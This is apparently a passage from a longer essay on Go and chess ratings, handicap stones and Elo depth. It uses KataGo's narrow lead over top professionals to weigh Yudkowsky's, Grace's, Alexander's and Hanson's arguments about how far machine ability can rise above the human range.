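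The model from the beginning of the section explains the increase. A stone is always worth about 14 points, but the random error in the final margin shrinks as players improve. If a stone is worth 100 Elo points, the stronger player wins 64% of games, which implies that the error has a standard deviation of about 39 points. The standard deviation falls to 20 points at 200 Elo points per stone, 13 or 14 at 302, and 10 at 430. A 14-point head start is often lost when the standard deviation is 39 points but usually lasts when it is 10.

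As players approach perfect play, their errors approach zero and a single stone decides every game, so a stone's value in Elo has no upper limit. Labelle lists "infinite" for a player three stones above the top professionals, where the God of Go is traditionally placed. A pawn in chess becomes worth more Elo as play improves for the same reason, but an advantage there also has to be large enough to avoid a draw.

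### Why Go and chess ratings can't be compared

Go ratings can't be meaningfully compared with chess ratings, because each rating list has an arbitrary starting number. Shin Jinseo's Go rating, for example, is higher than the 3,600 or so of the best chess engines and roughly 1,000 points above the best human chess players. Differences between ratings seem safer to compare, but they don't measure skill alone. A 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds in both games, and the rules affect those odds as much as skill does.

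Labelle shows this with tennis. If two players are rated by best-of-three matches instead of single sets, a small difference in their ratings grows by a factor of 1.5, and with best-of-five matches by 1.875. Neither player has improved, but the longer format leaves less to luck. A professional game of Go has about 108 moves per player, while the ninth game in Geneva had 41. If errors partly cancel over a longer game, Go ratings will spread out more than chess ratings, even before draws compress the chess ratings further. Moves within a game aren't independent like sets of tennis, so nobody can calculate a correction from the number of moves alone.

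Rating systems also give different predictions when the gap in strength is large. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C 94.1% of the time on one common curve and 95.4% on another. The best chess engines are roughly 800 points above the best humans. At that gap, the first curve gives the human an expected score of 1%, and the second gives about a quarter of that. Since the engine would win almost every game either way, it would take hundreds of games to tell which curve is right.

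Both curves assume that the expected score depends only on the difference between two ratings. KataGo's adversaries, which beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, violate this assumption completely. Leela violates it more mildly at rook odds. In Jerusalem, its performance rating was 2,321 against the whole field but 2,417 against the titled players. Seventeen games against titled players are too few to rule out chance, but Kaufman says the pattern is normal. Leela plays as though its opponent is strong enough to break even, so it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline.

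Another way to compare the games is to count levels of skill. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) defines a game's depth as the length of the longest chain of players in which each one beats the next at least 60% of the time. It gives Go a depth of at least 40 and chess at least 16. Each level is about 70 Elo points.

European ratings give some support to the Go figure. Researchers counted 13 classes between 20 kyu and 9 dan, each winning 75% of games against the class below. A 75% step is equivalent to about 2.7 steps of 60%, which gives 35 levels. The researchers rounded up because the classes had to coincide with whole ranks.

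The chess figure of 16 levels looks far too low, because 16 levels cover only about 1,130 Elo points. The weakest players in Jerusalem, rated about 1,900, were already 900 points below the best grandmasters, which would leave three or four levels for everyone from a good club player down to a beginner. The figure for 9 by 9 Go also looks too low. Cauwet and colleagues derive a depth of 14 from a range of 2,200 Elo points, but their own formula gives more than 30.

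Draws also distort the count of levels, because the definition, taken literally, requires the stronger player to win 60% of games. In the model with a band of draws, that takes a skill difference of 0.25 in Go and 1.1 in chess, so a level in chess is more than four times as large. Depth also measures only the distance from beginners to the best available player, because the chain can include only players who exist. A game with forty levels below its champion could therefore have fewer levels above the champion than a game with sixteen below.

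## What does a gap of a few stones say about ability above the human level?

Go became part of the argument about the limits of machine ability in March 2016, during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. The argument is about how close the best humans are to the highest possible ability. If they are near the top, a machine that overtakes them has little room left to improve, but if all human ability lies in a narrow band far below the top, a machine might cross that band quickly and keep improving.

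The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human ability spans a narrow band. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) calls human-level competence "a small and undistinguished region in possibility-space". Because DeepMind had fixed the date of the match in advance, he thought AlphaGo was unlikely to be Lee's equal on that date. He wrote that engines had been about as good as the best humans for "a week in late January". The 4–1 result fits his view but is weak evidence for it, because one or the other of two equal players would win at least four games out of five 37.5% of the time. After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added that machines might stay partly superhuman but beatable for longer than he had thought.

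Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of AI progress, came to a different view using the historical record. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and better than every human in 2017, so the crossing took about 30 years. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reports that chess programs took about four decades.

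Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) tries to reconcile the two. Its author, Scott Alexander, had once supported Yudkowsky with the example of Go. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it 11 stones, and less than twenty years later AlphaGo beat Lee. Grace's data persuaded him that the human range might be very wide. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that improved steadily along that scale would spend most of its time within the human range.

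None of this settles how much room there is above the best humans. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explicitly sets that question aside. Handicap games are directly relevant to it, but people draw opposite conclusions from them.

### Forty ranks below, one or two above

An amateur 1-dan is 30 ranks above a 30-kyu beginner, and an amateur 7-dan is six ranks higher. The best professionals are perhaps three stones above amateur 7-dan, so the human range is about 39 stones.

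Shin Jinseo won his match against KataGo with a head start of about 19 points. If that head start gives him exactly an even chance, then at 14 points per stone KataGo's lead is 1.4 stones, or 4% of the human range. If the true gap is 38 points, near the upper limit consistent with the match result, the lead is still only 7% of that range.

The total distance to perfect play may also be short. Nate Morse told Lantz he was fairly confident that a perfect player would gain no more than 14 points on KataGo over a game, and perhaps only 7 or 8. Adding 14 points to Shin's 19-point gap to KataGo would put Shin 33 points, or 2.4 stones, from perfect play. On that estimate, humans have covered about 94% of the distance from beginner to perfect play. Morse's main reason is that the top engines can barely beat each other. This is weak support, because professionals could barely beat each other either,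 and they shared mistakes that none of them noticed.

The percentages also depend heavily on where the scale starts. Alexander suspects that the worst human chess players play nearly as badly as anyone can, and the same is probably true of a 30-kyu Go player. Starting the scale there makes any lead at the top look small and mixes differences in ability with differences in practice, since most people have never studied Go. One forum contributor guesses that an average person could reach a few amateur dan with enough training, and that only about ten stones separate an unusually untalented person from the best player if both train hard. KataGo's 1.4 stones are 14% of that range, and nearly half of the three stones that traditionally separated the weakest professionals from the strongest.

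### Almost certain defeat

A lead of 1.4 stones, or about 19 points, decides nearly every even game. A player that far behind wins 9% of games at the professional rate of about 300 Elo points per stone, and 3% at the rate estimated for KataGo. A player 38 points behind wins between one game in a hundred and one in eight hundred.

Professionals had studied the game for centuries without finding those points, which Yudkowsky emphasizes in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. AlphaGo Zero, a version from October 2017, learned only by playing itself, without the opening sequences and tactics that people had worked out over generations. It passed the human level after three days. Yudkowsky recalls saying that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and thinks AlphaGo Zero supported his view.

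AlphaGo Zero showed that a machine can do without human knowledge of Go, but neither that result nor the handicap gap shows that the knowledge was poor. Players relying on it had climbed 39 ranks and were perhaps two or three short of the engines. Part of the remaining gap came from a lack of information rather than ability, because professionals improved once they could study with engines. Karlsson suggests that people who learn from AI may get past long-standing obstacles.

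The other argument for a large gap is how quickly programs improved. AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, and by January 2018 Fine Art was winning most of its games against professionals who received two stones. Yudkowsky says that in two years Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that "they're not really bothering any more". He understates how strong the programs were at the start. They had been beating professionals when given four stones since 2012, so they were only a few stones weaker.

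Even so, AlphaGo was a real jump over earlier programs. Google Research's *AlphaGo* reports that the engine won all but one of 500 games against the best of them, and still beat them after giving them four handicap stones. In a single project, it gained about as much on its rivals as programs had gained on professionals in the four years from 2008 to 2012, when the handicap they needed fell from nine stones to four.

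People disagree about what caused the jump. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was "overestimating how big a jump alphago is". One common explanation is that hardly anyone had invested heavily in Go programs before DeepMind did. If so, the two years show how quickly a rich company can catch up on neglected work, and progress would be smoother in a field where many companies already compete. Yudkowsky agrees that money and computing power mattered, but he expects similar jumps whenever someone has a big insight and a company puts its resources behind it.

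### One gap on several scales

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale. A contributor to the forum thread *How much stronger can AI be?* calls handicap stones, extra komi and win rate three legitimate but different measures of strength. Unlike komi, stones also test whether Black knows how to attack with them.

The table expresses a 19-point gap on each scale. The Elo figure for the human range assumes 100 Elo points per rank up to amateur 1-dan, 150 up to 7-dan and 300 above that. The 100-point figure is very uncertain.

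| Scale | Beginner to best human | Best human to engine | Engine's lead as a share of the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stones | 39 | 1.4 | 4% |
| Points | About 550, more than the whole board | 19 | 3% |
| Elo | About 4,800 | 410–580 | 9–12% |
| Weaker side's chance in an even game | Practically zero | 3–9% | – |
| Years of work on programs | About 30 | About 2 | 6% |
| Computing power per move | – | 3 to 15 times as much | – |

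The engines' lead over professionals is a larger share of the human range in Elo than in stones, because each stone changes the result of more games as play improves. Points can't measure the whole human range, since 39 ranks at 14 points each come to 546 points, and the board has only 361.

A chance of winning is hard to interpret without knowing how long the contest is. A player who wins 9% of single games has only about a 0.6% chance of winning a best-of-five match.

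Researchers took about 30 years to get Go programs from beginner to champion level, but AlphaGo Zero covered the same range in three days of training. The 30 years therefore don't give a fixed rate at which machines improve.

The last row uses the KataGo project's estimate that doubling the engine's speed adds 150 to 250 Elo points. At that rate, two to four doublings would cover the whole gap. The speedup needed is probably larger under match conditions, where extra search helps KataGo less. By this measure the gap looks easy to open, since an engine's owner can buy fifteen times the hardware, a speedup no human player could match.

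### From Go to other fields

Drawing a general lesson from the gap requires assuming that other tasks resemble Go in the relevant ways. Go has a highest possible result, which ordinary work often lacks, so a small gap could mean either that playing far better than humans is hard or that the game has no room for it.

A rough calculation suggests that the limit set by perfect play matters. KataGo's networks take up less than a gigabyte, and the largest language models of 2026 probably use at least a thousand times as many parameters. The forum contributor who put the trained human range at ten stones also guessed that doubling a network's size was worth about one stone at the level of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. At that rate, making a network a thousand times larger, which takes about ten doublings, would add about ten stones, far more than the distance Morse thinks is left. So either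 the gain per doubling falls sharply or Morse is badly wrong. If the gain falls because perfect play is near, the few stones above Shin are weak evidence about tasks with no such limit.

Yudkowsky draws this conclusion. He calls Go "a domain much less rich than the real world" and expects superior intelligence to achieve more where people understand the rules less well. His example is that someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would reject a diagram of an air conditioner as nonsense, because the physics behind it was unknown. In 2016 he saw AlphaGo's moves as a small-scale version of this, since professionals couldn't see why they were good even after AlphaGo had played them.

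Ten years later the comparison looks weaker for Go. Professionals have adopted many of the engines' moves, and Morse reports that Shin, commenting on his own championship games, sometimes rejects KataGo's recommendation as an error. But professionals could question the engines every day, and the final score showed which side was right. Someone given an unfamiliar plan for an economy or a medical treatment might have no system to question and no clear result to check the plan against.

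However, a richer field may also be harder for a machine to learn. A Go engine knows the exact result of every move it considers and can play millions of games against itself. In a 2019 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that planning is easy with a perfect model of the world, but that errors in the model quickly ruin the planning. He added that, with the trial-and-error methods of the time, a self-driving car would have to run off a cliff several times before learning to avoid it.

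Yudkowsky replies that people needed centuries to learn Go even though it is a closed system, so a machine that learns as much in three days might also learn quickly from the evidence people already have about the world. He argues that the real world would slow it down only if the missing facts were hard to acquire even for a very fast thinker. The economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in an older debate about sudden jumps in AI, puts more weight on accumulated knowledge and specialised parts. Hanson sees AlphaGo Zero as one more good, simple tool, and thinks broad ability takes complicated combinations of many tools. Results in Go can't settle this disagreement, because the game requires hardly any facts beyond its rules.

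The fixed board also sets the length of the task. A lead of 19 points over 108 moves is less than a fifth of a point per move. Suppose the random error in the result has a standard deviation of 13 points, a typical figure for professionals, and that errors on different moves are independent. The engine then wins 93% of full games. With the same advantage per move, it would win only 68% of contests one tenth as long. In contests ten times as long, it would lose about two in a million. A tiny advantage in each decision could therefore be decisive in a long business rivalry or a war. This assumes that mistakes add up, as they do in Go, where nobody can take back a move. In much other work, people can notice and correct mistakes, so a longer task may reduce the machine's advantage.

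It is also unclear which human range to use when applying this result to other fields. KataGo's lead of 1.4 stones is 4% of the range from beginner to champion, but 47% of the range among professionals. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. If a machine's lead over the best scientist were 4% of that range, it would be about 9% more productive (10 to the power of 0.036). If the lead were 47%, it would be about three times as productive. The comparison with professionals is fairer, since everyone in the laboratory is a trained scientist, but there is no reason why the proportion should be the same in Go and science.

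Alexander offers a reason to expect *less* headroom in some everyday tasks. He compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer that can run only Minecraft, so its owner builds a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Evolution didn't prepare people for board games, so a professional may be using the brain's power just as inefficiently. People should then be closer to the limit at things the brain evolved to do, such as recognising objects and moving around them. Alexander doubts that this explains much, because driving relies on those skills and people still differ widely in how well they drive.

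A single number can also hide a mix of strengths and weaknesses. KataGo gives professionals two stones, yet amateurs have beaten it by exploiting its blind spots. Alexander suggests that machines often seem human-level because they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. In a field broader than Go, the average could be even less informative, because one weak part may delay the whole job. Morse expects that AI in other fields will someday be as good as KataGo is at Go, and will still be fallible.

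A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, compares AI self-improvement to chess and argues that designing better machines may also bring diminishing returns. If the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, its intelligence grows roughly as *T* log *T* over time *T*. Intelligence would then be 20 times as high at *T* = 100 as at *T* = 10, whereas a rate proportional to intelligence would produce exponential growth. The argument assumes that machine design resembles a game in this respect, which the post calls plausible but uncertain. It also needs a scale for intelligence, and in Go the same progress can look steady when measured in Elo but nearly complete when measured in points.
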